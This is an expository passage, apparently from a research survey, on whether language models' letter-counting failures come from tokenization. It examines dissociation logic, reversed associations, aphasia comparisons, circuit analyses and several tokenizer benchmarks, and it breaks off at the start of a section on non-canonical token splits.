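Separating the letters improves counting and harms performance on meaning. The evaluator can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain these changes. The test is designed for cases where the same questions appear in both conditions, and it ignores questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times. If spacing made no real difference, each remaining question would be as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

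If *b* questions change from wrong to right and *c* change from right to wrong, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

The 1 is a continuity correction, which accounts for *b* and *c* being whole numbers. When spacing makes no difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty.

For letter counting, the result is (|80 − 4| − 1)² / 84 = 5,625 / 84, about 67.0. For word meaning, it is (|6 − 34| − 1)² / 40 = 729 / 40, about 18.2. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 18.2 about once in 50,000 tests, and a value of at least 67.0 far less often. Both changes are therefore real, and they go in opposite directions.

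The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the evaluator had written ten questions about each of 20 words, one word with a badly learned spelling could account for ten of the changes, and the result would look stronger than it is.

### Why the scale does not matter

Percentages on two different tasks are hard to compare. A rise from 55 to 60 percent on an easy test may reflect less improvement than a rise from 90 to 92 percent on a hard one. This is a serious problem for many claims about models, because researchers often report that a change helped one task more than another.

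Suppose that separating the letters had raised the meaning score from 92 to 95 percent instead of lowering it. Counting would still have gained more, 38 points against 3. But the meaning score could have risen by at most 8 points, and a scale that stretches the distance between 93 and 95 percent could make the two gains equal. Whether the change helped counting more would then depend on the choice of scale.

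A crossover doesn't have this problem. Let *u* be any rescaling of the counting scores, and *v* any rescaling of the meaning scores, that maps higher percentages to higher values. Then *u*(93) is more than *u*(55), and *v*(78) is less than *v*(92), so counting still goes up and meaning still goes down.

Like any DD2 pattern, the crossover also can't be a resource artefact.

### Adding a task without letters

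The evaluator cannot yet conclude much about counting from the crossover. The model counts separated letters well, but it may have seen many spelled-out words in training, together with remarks about how many letters they contain. The evaluator therefore adds a third task, giving the model a list of common words, each a single token, and asking how many times one of them occurs. To match the question about the e's in "seventeen", the list would have nine words, one of which occurs four times. The model gets 94 percent of these questions right.

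This makes it hard to argue that the model lacks the concept of how many times something occurs. It counts ordinary words in ordinary text about as accurately as separated letters, and does much worse only when the letters are inside a word. A model can fail the control task. Qwen-32B, for instance, often gave the wrong length for lists of single-token words. If the model in the example had also scored 55 percent on the control task, the evaluator would have had to consider a general problem with counting.

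The errors with joined letters could still come from either an interface limit or a use failure. To find out which, the evaluator could leave the word joined and tell the model to spell it before counting. This instruction would be little help to a model that has never learned the spelling.

### Ruling out a single process

The proof that a single damaged system can't produce DD2 assumes that more of the resource never lowers a score. But a single process might help one task and hinder another. Suppose *p* measures how strongly the model treats a string of letters as one word. A high *p* could make the model better at answering questions about meaning but worse at counting letters. If separating the letters lowers *p*, that change alone can produce the crossover.

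In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. The evaluator in the example can get one by testing a smaller model with joined letters.

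| Model and input | Letter counting | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, joined letters | 40% | 80% |
| Larger model, joined letters | 55% | 92% |
| Larger model, separated letters | 93% | 78% |

Going from the smaller model to the larger one raises both scores. Separating the letters then raises one and lowers the other.

In Dunn and Kirsner's formulation, the conditions of an experiment determine how efficiently a process works, and this efficiency, *p*, determines the score *t* on a task: *t* = *g*(*p*). If both tasks depend on one process, we have

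*t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*).

Dunn and Kirsner assume that both functions are monotonic, meaning that each only rises or only falls as *p* grows. One may rise while the other falls, so the assumption allows the whole-word process described above.

In order of counting score, the three conditions score 40, 55 and 93. If *g*₁ is monotonic, *p* must either rise or fall steadily across this sequence. If *g*₂ is also monotonic, the meaning scores must move in only one direction too. But they rise from 80 to 92 and then fall to 78. No values of *p* and no pair of monotonic functions can produce this pattern, so at least one more process must be involved.

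Psychologists often draw this as a state-trace plot, in which each condition is a point that plots its score on one task against its score on the other. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, a study of how people rate sentences, explains that a single process restricts the points to a one-dimensional line. With monotonic functions, the line must always rise or always fall. *Interactions of working and long-term memory* uses such a plot to compare memory for small and large sets of items, on the grounds that a double dissociation can be misleading.

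More than one process may be involved even when the points do fall on such a line. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* explains, for face recognition, that several processes can produce a single monotonic curve if they depend on one another in the right way. The conditions may also fail to distinguish two processes. Without the separated letters, the example would have only two points, both scores would rise from one to the other, and nothing would suggest a second process.

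Using the smaller model is the weakest part of the argument. The proof requires *g*₁ and *g*₂ to be the same in all three conditions, but a different model may turn the same *p* into different scores, for instance because it has more trouble with the four-option format. The evaluator could more safely get the third point from the larger model, perhaps by putting several pages of irrelevant text before each question. If this lowered both scores, the evaluator would have a reversed association within one set of weights.

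### Two processes need not be independent

Two processes can produce a reversed association even if they are functionally dependent, meaning that one determines the other, so that *p*₂ = *h*(*p*₁) for some function *h*. Kadlec and van Rooij proved in *Beyond Existence* that this can happen even if *g*₁, *g*₂ and *h* are all monotonic. Dunn and Kirsner had also thought that a reversed association could occur only if the processes were functionally independent.

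Their proof is a counterexample. Suppose that the score on one task is the sum of two processes, *t*₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₂, so that more of either process always helps. Suppose also that *p*₂ = −*p*₁², so that *p*₂ falls whenever *p*₁ rises. Then *t*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. The score on a second task, such as *t*₂ = 2*p*₁ + *p*₂, keeps rising past that point, which completes the pattern.

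| *p*₁ | *p*₂ = −*p*₁² | *t*₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ | *t*₂ = 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Both scores rise between the first two rows, and they move in opposite directions between the last two. This is a reversed association, although anyone who knows *p*₁ can calculate *p*₂. (The negative values are harmless, since adding a constant to *p*₂ would shift the scores without changing the pattern.)

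In the letter example, *p*₁ might be the model's access to whole words and *p*₂ its access to letters. The reversed association is evidence that the two are distinct, but improving one may always make the other worse.

Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that the stronger conclusion, that the processes are independent, follows from a reversed association if each task depends on only one process and all the functions are monotonic. Few real tasks depend on only one process, and in the example both tasks require the model to understand the question. The conclusion also follows if all the functions run in the same direction, but then the crossover alone is enough to rule out a single process, and the smaller model is unnecessary.

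The control task is more informative for an evaluator than the mathematics. A reversed association shows that one quantity can't explain both sets of scores, but it doesn't identify the processes involved, and one of them could still be a poor grasp of counting. The evaluator has reason to think that the model can count because it counted separated letters and listed words correctly in the control task.

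### Predicting where a model will fail

In the tests so far, researchers look for two changes in opposite directions. Others predict that an effect will be absent because the model lacks a component. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, a study of people with aphasia (a loss of language ability) after a stroke. They wanted to know whether people name things in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds.

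Their model was LLaVA 1.6, which can describe pictures in text. LLaVA chooses among words but never assembles their sounds, because it outputs text tokens. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if people use two stages, a damaged LLaVA should make meaning-based errors on the same pictures as patients, but should not match them on errors that arise from the sounds of words.

Yang and colleagues added random noise to LLaVA's weights in one of its 40 layers at a time, varying the strength of the noise and the share of units affected, and repeated this with 50 sets of random numbers. After each change, the model named 175 pictures from a standard clinical test, for a total of about 37 million attempts. They compared its answers with those of 88 patients who had taken the same test, most of them many times. A classifier sorted the model's answers into eight categories. For each category, the researchers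 calculated a rank correlation, which is high if the pictures that often produce this kind of answer in patients also do so in the model.

| Category | Possible answer to a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "shoe" | match | 0.44 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | match | 0.41 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | match | 0.32 |
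| No response | | left open | 0.42 |
| Nonword resembling the target | "cag" | left open | 0.35 |
| Related in sound only | "mat" | no match | 0.11 |
| Nonword unlike the target | "plimber" | no match | 0.08 |

All six firm predictions were correct. The two categories left open also matched, so six categories matched in total, including correct answers. The correlations for the other two were too small to distinguish from zero.

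The missing correlations are strong evidence only if the study would probably have found them had they existed. One correlation can be statistically significant and another not, even though the two hardly differ. Here the 95 percent interval is 0.17 to 0.46 for errors related in meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for errors related in sound, so the intervals overlap. By a rough calculation from these intervals, the two correlations differ by about two standard errors, which is borderline. The correlations for sound errors and correct answers differ much more clearly, by about four standard errors.

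Unreliable measurements can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Yang and colleagues report a reliability above 0.998, but this is for the model's error rates with different random numbers. The patients' rates may be much less reliable. Their reliability would have to be about 0.12 to reduce a true correlation of 0.32 to an observed 0.11, which seems unlikely with more than 900 responses per picture. Noise is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

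The correlation may also not be missing in every layer. When the noise was in layer 19, the model's sound errors correlated with the patients' at 0.27. This was the highest value among 40 layers, so luck probably contributed to it, but it does not fit well with the claim that the model has nothing in common with patients here.

The six matches are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. Some pictures, such as a stethoscope, are hard for both patients and the model, and this alone could produce matches in several kinds of answer. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the match for nonwords to overall difficulty. They need this explanation because the standard theory assigns nonword errors to the sound stage, which LLaVA lacks.

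The most serious problem is that the pattern of six matches and two misses depends on the software used to run the model. Yang and colleagues tested four smaller models in a different program, and only one or two categories matched. When they ran the original LLaVA in that program, it did no better than the smaller models. The lack of a sound stage therefore can't be the only reason for the pattern.

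A predicted null result is still better than one that researchers explain afterward, because the prediction could have failed. The result would be stronger if the researchers had named the smallest correlation that would count against their prediction. The interval for sound errors excludes a correlation of 0.3 but not one of 0.2. The best remedy is to give a model a component that handles speech sounds and see whether the missing match appears, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The letter-counting example already works this way, since the failure largely goes away when the evaluator supplies the letters.

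### Damaging models to find their parts

Researchers can choose where to damage a language model, which neuropsychologists can't do with a patient's brain. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), an earlier paper from the group behind the LLaVA study, illustrates a risk in comparing the results with patients. The researchers used statistical models trained on patient data to predict the location of brain damage from a person's errors. When they entered a damaged language model's errors instead, mostly meaning-based errors led to different predicted locations from mostly sound-based ones. But the separation was already present in the statistical models because of their training on patients, and the paper acknowledges that this may explain the apparent dissociation, rather than anything in the language model.

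*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct search in 11 models. The researchers switched off attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different parts of a text, until the model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich resembled the speech of people with a particular kind of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers used a classifier trained on patient transcripts to determine when the resemblance was close enough.

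The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, but further tests gave evidence against the models having separate parts for grammar and for meaning. In the typical model, the heads that produced Broca-like speech and those that produced Wernicke-like speech overlapped by 54 percent of the smaller set, far more than chance would predict. The search had found damage that produced a certain label on one prompt, and when the damaged models answered other prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers, although their language was usually worse in general. The paper also cites Roll and colleagues, who concluded that the errors of damaged language models do not really resemble human aphasia.

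Chater's warning against inferring separate systems from a double dissociation also applies to language models. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* makes the same point with the example of a simple electrical system that is damaged piece by piece.

### Comparing circuits

Researchers can also look for a circuit, meaning the parts of a model that are sufficient for a task. Suppose a model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and correctly continues with "are". The researchers run it again on the same words, but replace its internal activity outside the proposed circuit with the activity for "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is sufficient for the task.

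They measure this with a faithfulness score,

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀),

where *m* is the full model's performance on the original text, *m*₀ is its performance on the altered text, and *m*_C is its performance when only the circuit receives the original. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. By testing one task's circuit on another task, researchers can find out whether the two tasks rely on the same machinery.

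Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used this method in five models to compare formal tasks, which concern the form of language, such as matching verbs to subjects, with functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital. Circuits for two formal tasks shared hardly more connections than circuits for a formal and a functional task, which is evidence against a single "language region" like the one many neuroscientists see in the brain.

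When Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other circuits' tasks, however, a division appeared. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks of different kinds, depending on the direction. All these scores are low, so most circuits are of little use for any task but their own. Whether the two kinds of ability are dissociated depends on which measure one prefers. They consider faithfulness valid because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most.

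The later study by Kisako and colleagues is closer to the problem of input formats. The model used relatively similar circuits for arithmetic in digits, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and the same arithmetic in words. When it only had to write out the expression in words without calculating, it used a rather different circuit, even though the input was the same. The circuit therefore depended more on the operation than on the form of the input. Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from those for grammar and word meaning, which fits reports of people with severe aphasia who can still calculate.

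Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with few connections in common need not be independent, because a small number of shared connections may account for much of what each circuit does. Similar circuits can also produce different scores. Qwen3-8B, one of the models they studied closely, solved 91 percent of the problems in digits but only 77 percent of those in words, though it apparently used much the same machinery for both. The lower score alone could therefore lead someone to underestimate the model's arithmetic.

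## Do failures with letters follow the tokenizer?

People usually blame the tokenizer when a language model miscounts letters. If they are right, a model's errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. Several research groups have tested this, and their results seem to conflict, partly because long words are hard for other reasons.

### What the tokenizer account predicts

Tokenization preserves the information a model needs to count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the tokens contain zero, one and two r's, for a total of three. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with about 200,000 tokens, this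 would take 26 × 200,000 = 5.2 million numbers, most of them zero.

The tokenizer account therefore has to be that models learn the spelling of tokens imperfectly, and so make more mistakes when long tokens hide many letters. Of two words with the same length, the one with fewer and longer tokens should then be harder. But more tokens also mean more letter counts to add up, which could make the other word harder. Researchers have to choose one prediction beforehand, because an account that allows both can explain any result.

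Tests of whether failures follow the tokenizer also have to rule out three other influences. Long words give more chances for error in any format. Common words usually get a single token, but models have also seen them more often. And a high count may be harder to get right than a low one, even for a model that receives every letter separately.

Arithmetic provides a clear example of a tokenizer effect. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports how often models misalign digits when adding long numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of up to three and makes fewer of these errors when the number of digits is divisible by three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 show the same pattern, but models that read single digits do not. A pattern that repeats exactly every three digits is hard to explain any other way. Yet the models that read single digits tended to make more of these errors overall, so a tokenizer can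 influence where errors occur without being their main cause.

### English words and random strings

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) looked for a tokenizer effect by comparing each English word with a random string of letters of the same length. They tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Random strings contain few common letter sequences, so tokenizers split them into shorter tokens, averaging 1.892 characters against 3.169 for English words. A nine-letter word takes about three tokens, and a random string of nine letters takes about five.

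The models had to say how long a string was, whether it contained a certain letter, whether it was a palindrome, which string in a list was longest, and how many single-letter changes would turn one string into another. They first saw zero, one or four worked examples. Some models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. These tests and a sixth task on long texts gave 197 comparisons between English and random material. After correction for multiple comparisons, 25 differences were significant, and the random material was easier in 23 of them.

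This is strong evidence against the common idea that models do badly on random strings because they have never seen them before. Larni and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer explains most of the significant gaps. Their results for string length, with four worked examples, are less uniform than this suggests:

| Model | Reasoning mode | English words correct | Random strings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
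| Qwen3.5-2B | off | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 91.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | on | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | on | 94.5% | 100% |

The smallest model did 11.5 points better on English words, and the next larger model in the same family did 18 points worse on them. The first difference is not statistically significant after the correction, but by a rough calculation the two gaps differ by more than five standard errors. Models in one family normally share a tokenizer, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain why the gap changes direction. Perhaps the form of the input matters little until a model is good enough at counting.

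### Why long words complicate the result

Larni and colleagues also sorted the words by their number of tokens. Without reasoning or worked examples, the models gave the correct length for 97.7 percent of one-token English words but only 46.2 percent of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning, accuracy was 100 percent for one-token words and 75 percent for those with six or more. The 97.7 percent figure comes from only 44 answers, 43 of them correct, but the drop to 46.2 percent is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

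The drop is poor evidence that tokens hide letters, because words with more tokens are also longer. Even at two letters per token, a six-token word has twelve letters. Since the task was to give the word's length, longer words also had larger correct answers. One-token words such as "getter" are also more common than most six-token words. A model that received every letter separately might show the same decline.

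If long tokens hide letters, English words should be harder than random strings of the same length, and they mostly were. English words should also become easier when the tokenizer splits them into more pieces, but they became harder. Larni and colleagues attribute both results to tokenization, which explains the second only if the added length outweighs the benefit of smaller tokens.

They also point out that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens. Unlike the original comparison, this one doesn't match the strings and words by length. Going by the averages, four tokens hold about eight random letters but about thirteen letters of English, so the English words were at a disadvantage unrelated to hidden spelling.

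Individual mistakes also don't show whether failures follow the tokenizer. Gemma4-31B gave eleven as the number of letters in "undeclared", which has ten. Its tokenizer splits the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared". Larni and colleagues report that nearly all off-by-one errors occurred in words with multi-letter tokens. But nearly all English words have such tokens, so the same is probably true of the correct answers.

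The comparison at equal length remains the best evidence in SyntaxBench, but it changes more than token size because it also replaces a familiar word with a meaningless string. A model might go through an odd string letter by letter but answer from a general impression when it sees a word it knows, which would be a use failure. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Every model tested there counted list items 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately when the items were random strings instead of common words, although each random item had about four times as many tokens. Counting items doesn't require knowing how they are spelled, so hidden letters cannot explain this advantage. The paper notes that random strings are also easier to tell apart.

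### What reasoning mode changed

Qwen3.6-27B made a few errors on string length without written reasoning and none in 400 questions with it. Reasoning should not have helped if the tokenizer were an absolute barrier. The model must have learned the spelling of the tokens well enough to work with them, at least for words of this kind.

However, reasoning made the same model worse at recognizing palindromes when it was given four worked examples. Its accuracy fell from 95.2 to 88.6 percent. It still recognized strings that were not palindromes, but it accepted only 77 percent of the real palindromes, down from 91 percent. With no worked examples, reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent. Tokenization cannot easily explain this reversal, because the test strings were the same each time.

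Larni and colleagues report that reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, but it is doubtful that the model reasoned at all. They recorded an average of zero reasoning tokens, and with four worked examples its scores in the thinking and non-thinking modes were identical to the decimal on four of six tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B is also a poor comparison, because its "non-thinking" setting left reasoning on and only stopped counting it. With four worked examples, 38 percent of its answers in that setting were unusable. Larni and colleagues counted unusable answers as wrong, so some apparent failures with letters were failures of answer format.

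The sixth task was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. No model could do it reliably. With four worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B got 6.75 percent correct and the others 0.5 percent or less. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, and a model would have to keep count through much of this text to locate the positions. DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote only 381 tokens of reasoning on average, too few to count that far one character at a time, though the limit was 8,192. About a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts produced no usable answer. Larni and colleagues reasonably describe the poor results as a failure to maintain a counter. Scores on both English and random text are too low to show whether the tokenizer matters.

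### Letters counted and letters located

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) compared ordinary words with each other instead of using random strings. They sampled 175,000 strings from a large collection of text, with equal numbers of each length from four to ten characters, and tested seven models from 2023 and 2024. The models had to count a given letter, count the different letters in a word, or give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. They averaged 50.3 percent, but results differed greatly between tasks.

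Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word. A negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Size of correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of token containing the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | |
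| Count different letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | |
| Find first occurrence | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens hardly mattered when models counted a letter, while the length of the word and the true count mattered more. But accuracy in locating a letter fell as the token containing it got longer. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, that token's length had the strongest correlation with accuracy in both position tasks, at −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last.

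These are simple correlations, so the effects of word length and tokenization may be mixed together. We can estimate what would remain at equal length with a partial correlation,

*r* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)),

where *r*₁ is the correlation of correct answers with the number of tokens, *r*₂ is their correlation with word length, and *r*₃ is the correlation between word length and the number of tokens. For counting a letter, *r*₁ is −0.048 and *r*₂ is −0.209. Suppose that *r*₃ is 0.5, since longer words usually have more tokens. The partial correlation is then about +0.07, so that at equal length, words with more tokens would be slightly easier. This is the direction that the tokenizer account predicts. A correlation near zero can thus conceal a real effect that word length cancels out, though in this case the effect would be small.

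The same formula makes the result for positions more convincing. For GPT-4o's search for the last occurrence, *r*₁ is now the correlation with the length of the token containing the letter, which is −0.259, and *r*₂ is −0.180. No positive value of *r*₃ can bring the partial correlation closer to zero than −0.19. For the first occurrence, the limit is −0.21. Word length therefore cannot fully explain GPT-4o's trouble with letters inside long tokens. GPT-3.5 did not show the same pattern for the last occurrence, where its correlation with token length was only −0.01.

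We would expect models to perform differently at counting and locating letters if they encode roughly which letters a token contains but encode their order less reliably. Counting r's requires only the number of r's in each token, while finding the position of an r requires the order of the letters in its token and the lengths of all the tokens before it.

The strong correlation with the true count needs more caution. In tests of small open models, Datta and colleagues found that the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was. A model that does this is right whenever the letter occurs once and wrong whenever it occurs three times, so its accuracy correlates negatively with the true count even though it isn't counting. Accuracy in that study was close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Uzan and Pinter also found that models tended to undercount, so a preference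 for small numbers may account for part of the correlation they found.

### Testing the popular explanations

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) directly tested three explanations for counting errors, using 500 English words and nine models. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4 percent of the words, and the other models did so in 27 to 61 percent.

Xu and Ma tested the tokenizer explanation by giving the models separated letters. Accuracy did not noticeably improve, and they concluded that the explanation was wrong. They reasoned that if tokenization causes the errors, separating the letters must improve accuracy, but this holds only if no other obstacle remains. A model that lacks access to individual letters and also counts badly may still fail after the letters are separated. The result therefore shows that tokenization was not the only obstacle for these models,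 which is less than Xu and Ma claim.

The second explanation was that models have seen too little text at the level of letters. Xu and Ma gave them film reviews and short messages as sequences of single letters and asked for the sentiment. Accuracy fell only a little and stayed far above chance, so the models could evidently combine letters into words. But judging sentiment does not require an exact count, and a reader who misses a few letters will usually still get it right.

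Xu and Ma's third test is the most useful for separating causes. Theoretical work by Yehudai and colleagues had suggested that counting gets harder as a text contains more different letters. Xu and Ma kept word length at 8 or 12 letters and varied the number of different letters, then kept that number fixed and varied word length. GPT-4o and Llama 3 became less accurate once words reached about ten letters, but not when words contained more different letters. This is evidence that word length has its own effect on accuracy, although the experiment did not hold the number of tokens constant.

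Xu and Ma's results include use failures, in which a model has an ability but doesn't apply it. When they told GPT-4o to reason before answering, its accuracy on all four tasks approached 100 percent. Models specialized in programming could write Python code that solved the tasks perfectly, but often failed when asked the same questions without a request for code.

### Blaming the tokenizer without testing it

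In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested practical tasks instead of single words, such as masking digits in a phone number, reading a map made of text symbols and identifying the winner in Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row. They sorted errors into two kinds. In tokenization-induced errors, the model misreads text because several symbols share a token. For example, DeepSeek-V3 misread a Gomoku board whose stones the tokenizer had merged. In overthinking, the model writes so much that it loses track of the task, as when DeepSeek-R1 used more than 12,000 tokens to break down a simple row of the board. The examples show that such errors occur, but a wrong answer about a merged row doesn't prove that the merging caused it, because the same model might misread the row even with a space between the stones.

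Reasoning models' scores show how much models can do with the tokens they have. DeepSeek-V3 never reconstructed a text from a record of keystrokes, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with essentially the same tokenizer, succeeded 94 percent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly recognized 42 percent of diagonal lines in Gomoku with a small reasoning budget and 97 percent with a large one. The reasoning models often wrote out the symbols one by one, which they could do only because they had learned what the tokens contained. Tokenization may well have made these extra steps necessary, but the models could still get the information they needed.

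Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TASE*, draw a stronger conclusion, though their evidence is weaker. They gave more than 30 models tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, such as counting the parts of a written character or recognizing one drawn as a grid of ones and zeros. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6 percent, while people averaged 89.2 percent. They take the low scores as support for "tokenizer blindness", but a model could receive every cell of the grid as a separate token and still fail to recognize the shape. Scores were also lower in Chinese and Korean than in English. The tokenizer could explain this, but a lack of training text could explain it equally well, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

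### Claims about better tokenizers

Anyone who blames tokenizers for these failures will want to know which tokenizer is best. Researchers often compare tokenizers by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of a text. A lower number means better prediction. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines the common claim that this measure does not depend on the tokenizer.

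They began with untrained models that consider every token equally likely. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, such a model needs log₂ *V* bits for each token, so

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ *V*.

A larger vocabulary raises the second factor but lowers the first, because each token covers more text. On English text, the product is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so a model with this vocabulary scores better than the others before training.

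Schaeffer and Koyejo also checked whether lower bits per byte means better performance after training. Across 85 versions of one model, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer, the correlation was −0.30 for a set of mathematics problems and 0.02 for a test of grammar. They did not study letter tasks, but their results are a reason not to assume that a tokenizer with lower bits per byte will improve performance on those tasks.

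Tao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.989 between bits per character and a rival measure, but their data combined models of very different sizes, and larger models did better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. SyntaxBench's decline from 97.7 to 46.2 percent apparently combines several models too. If the weaker models split words into more tokens, they would contribute more of the answers for words with many tokens and make the decline steeper. Plotting a separate curve for each model, at a fixed word length, would keep differences between models and differences in word length from affecting the result.

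### Which models still fail

Many of these results describe models that companies have since replaced. Among the newer open-weight models in SyntaxBench, those with 20 billion parameters or more can nearly always tell whether a word contains a letter, and they usually get the word's length right. Counting the changes needed to turn one string into another is harder. With four worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B was correct for 89 percent of pairs, while no other model exceeded 43 percent. Qwen3.6-27B, which was perfect on length in reasoning mode, scored only 30 percent on this task. It did slightly better on English words than on random strings, and some other models did better on random strings, so larger tokens are unlikely to be the main difficulty.

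In SubTokenTest, GPT-5, the strongest closed model with detailed scores, got at least 94 percent on the keystroke, map and Gomoku tasks, but only 40 percent on encoding and decoding ciphers, and it aligned only 36 percent of tables correctly. The cipher score is low partly because one wrong character made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each character right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get a whole 91-character text right only about 40 percent of the time. GPT-5's cipher answers averaged 0.96 on a scale of similarity to the correct answers that runs from 0 to 1.

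None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6, and the model in the "seventeen" video that Landymore described was not GPT-6 either.

Near-perfect scores leave little room for a tokenizer effect to appear. Qwen3.6-27B scored 100 percent on both English and random strings, but one may still be harder for it than the other. Even with no errors in 200 questions, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. Longer strings or a ban on written reasoning might reveal a difference.

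A model can also answer correctly from memory, as may happen with "strawberry". A freshly generated random string is very unlikely to have appeared in training together with its length, so the high scores on random strings in SyntaxBench are better evidence of ability than correct answers about "strawberry".

Developers can also teach a model to count one letter without giving it a general skill. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, trained GPT-4o further on 7,790 words with the number of r's in each, and then tested it on 7,790 other words. The results also show what happened to letters it had not practised:

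| Further training | Errors on r | Errors on m | Errors on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.25% | 11.77% | 12.98% |
| Counting r | 0.74% | 1.60% | 12.61% |
| Counting m | 5.28% | 0.55% | 13.00% |
| Counting a | 8.42% | 4.85% | 0.44% |

The test words were new, so the model had not simply memorized answers. Conde and colleagues suggest that it learned how many r's each token contains. This would explain the improvement on r but not the one on m, because the training examples gave no information about m. GPT-4o must already have known a good deal about where the m's were and learned from the r examples to use that knowledge. It is unclear why the same training barely helped with the letter a.

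## What changes when a model reads the same text in smaller pieces?

A correlation between tokenization and errors can always have another cause, such as word length. Researchers can address this problem by giving a model the same word twice, split into different tokens each time. The word's length, its meaning and the correct answer stay the same, so none of them can explain a change in the score.

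Anyone who can run a model on their own computer can split its input into smaller pieces, because the tokenizer is a separate program. They skip some of the tokenizer's merges and give the model the IDs of smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. Unlike typing spaces between the letters, this doesn't change the text.

### Three ways to split "hugs"

A tokenizer's canonical tokenization of a text is the one split that it normally produces. Any other valid split is non-canonical. The small vocabulary from the Hugging Face lesson contains seven letters, "ug", "un" and "hug", so it allows exactly three ways to split "hugs":

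| Split | Tokens | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | hug, s | 9, 5 |
| In between | h, ug, s | 2, 7, 5 |
| Character-level | h, u, g, s | 2, 6, 1, 5 |

Only the character-level split contains a 1, the number for g, so a model could find the g without knowing the spelling of any longer token. The intermediate split has more tokens than the canonical one but still has no separate token for g. Real vocabularies allow far more splits. A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 places to cut, so "unbelievable" could have up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 splits, and a random split is one of these.

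### How much performance survives

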